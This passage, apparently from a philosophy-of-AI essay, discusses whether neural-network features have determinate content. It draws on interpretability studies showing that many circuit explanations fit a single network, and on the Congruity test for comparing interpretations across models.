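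For modular addition, the features on the list are circles of different frequencies. When *p* = 59, the nearest neighbours of 10 on a circle with frequency 3 are 30 and 49. On a circle with frequency 17, they are 3 and 17. If a state's neighbours determined its content, 10 would have different content on each circle, although both circles help the network add correctly. McCracken and colleagues relabel the numbers so that all such circles look alike, which amounts to treating the frequency as irrelevant.

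The networks may not use matrix multiplication. McCracken and colleagues report that Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and concluded that they used a different method, based on sorting the reorderings into subsets called cosets. One team could be mistaken, but several explanations of the same network can also pass the usual tests.

### One network with thousands of explanations

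Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show that this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three units each. They looked for explanations in two ways:

- **Find a circuit, then interpret it.** They ran every possible part of the network by itself. Eighty-five parts computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit.
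- **Choose an algorithm, then look for it.** They tested two ways of computing XOR. One checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. The other checks whether only the first is on or only the second is. A match was perfect if copying activations from one input to another always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. There were 159 perfect matches, and both algorithms had some.

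One unit can have more than one reading. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when neither input is on, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are. The unit computes OR if we count any activation above 0.25 as "true", and AND if we count only those above 0.75. Both readings fit every activation, and knowing more about the unit's inputs would not help us choose between them.

A role holist can reply that both readings leave out part of the role. The unit has three levels of activation, so perhaps it stands for the number of inputs that are on. This is a good reply for this unit, but it assumes that content should reflect every level. It also gives no way to choose between explanations that assign the same work to different units. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. Some of these cases might be better described as duplication, but the perfect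 matches for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss.

As the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by starting with circuits grew from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding more than about four gates did not reduce it further.

There is evidence of the same problem in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits are not unique in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Two standard ways of disabling neurons also gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Some apparent explanations may therefore depend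 on the testing method.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defends the opposite view, that each network has an ideal explanation for researchers to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a faithful explanation to match the network's activations at every layer as well as its outputs. This standard would rule out many of the candidates, and for the unit with three levels it would favour the reading with three values. But a complete list of weights and activations would match best. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to compress what they explain, so someone still has to decide how much detail to give up.

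### Comparing interpretations without writing them down

If each network has many explanations, comparing one explanation of each could make two similar networks look different. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid this by comparing sets of networks. They call a network an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes how it does the task. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. In practice the sets only have to be close:

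$$d_H(I_1, I_2) < \varepsilon$$

Here *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the two sets of implementations. The distance between them is the greatest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other.

Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a test called Congruity:

1. Find the parts of each network that don't matter to the task.
2. Change those parts to make two altered copies of each network, which should still have the original's interpretation.
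3. Check whether a copy of the first network has activations more like its sibling's than like those of a copy of the second network. Do the same for the second network.
4. Repeat this for *n* rounds and count how often the sibling was closer.

If *s* is that count, the score is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

In 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. If the sibling is closer in 100 of them, the activations don't show which copies belong together, and the score is 1. The score is 0.2 if the sibling is closer in 180, and 0 if it is always closer.

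Sun and Toneva first used networks whose methods they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six methods by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each, with different architectures and weights. Networks that used the same method scored high with one another. The scores also reflected how similar different methods were, averaging 0.43 between sorting methods but only 0.01 between sorting and counting methods.

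They then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If a small model shares its interpretation with a large one, researchers could study the small one instead. Sun and Toneva suggest doing so for the Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

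The experiment with known methods is better evidence than the one with language models. Language models in the same family share much of their design and training, so their activations could be alike for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. No family in that experiment contained models with two different known circuits, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of shared design and training.

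The test also doesn't determine which interpretation two networks share, or how detailed it is. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the level of comparison depends entirely on which changes researchers make in step 2. Few networks will count as implementing the same interpretation if we allow only changes that preserve every intermediate value, but if we allow any change that preserves the answers, every network that solves the task will count.

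### Choosing how finely to describe a role

This applies to roles in general. Block defined conceptual role as total causal role "abstractly described", and a description can be more or less abstract. For two networks that add perfectly, one by the Clock method and one by the Pizza method, sameness depends on the grain of the description:

| What the description of the role includes | Do the two networks' circles have the same role? |
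|---|---|
| The final answer to every sum | Yes |
| The way different frequencies narrow down the answer | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| How the network combines the two numbers | No |
| Every weight and activation | No, and two Pizza networks will usually differ too |

All four descriptions can cover the whole network, so choosing between them is not quite the same as choosing which links to count. A coarse description may include every link and still leave out small differences in each. For example, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that trained networks still added perfectly when researchers replaced ReLU with various other functions. The replacement changed what every neuron passes on, so every feature's role changed under a fine description but stayed the same under one based on its contribution to the answers.

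A natural reply is that the purpose of an explanation determines how detailed it must be. To know whether a network will add correctly, we need only its final answers. To predict what will happen when we remove all but one of its circles, we need to know whether it uses midpoints, because a Pizza network with one circle will fail on numbers nearly opposite each other on that circle, while a Clock network will not. Experiments can show whether a description is detailed enough for a given purpose. This is an advantage over the distinction between analytic and other inferences, for which philosophers never agreed on a test.

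Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar reply, that several explanations are acceptable if each one helps us predict or control the network. But they found conflicting explanations even after fixing what they wanted to explain and what kind of explanation they would accept. A purpose can rule out descriptions that are too coarse and still leave more than one.

The reply also brings back part of the molecularist's problem. Just as a molecularist has to say which links fix content, someone who appeals to purpose has to say which differences in role matter. Once the purpose is fixed, that often can be tested. But a researcher who studies accuracy could say that the Clock and Pizza circles have the same content, while one who studies damage to the network says that they don't, and both would be right. That is acceptable if "same content" is shorthand for "similar enough for this use", but it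 is a problem for anyone who thinks that a feature's content is a fact about the network, whoever is studying it.

Such a person might look for a purpose in how the networks were trained. Training rewarded them for correct answers, so perhaps only differences that affect the answers should count. But this standard is too coarse to identify features. Networks that arrange the numbers along a line also give correct answers, so it would not distinguish their features from those of networks that arrange the numbers on a circle.
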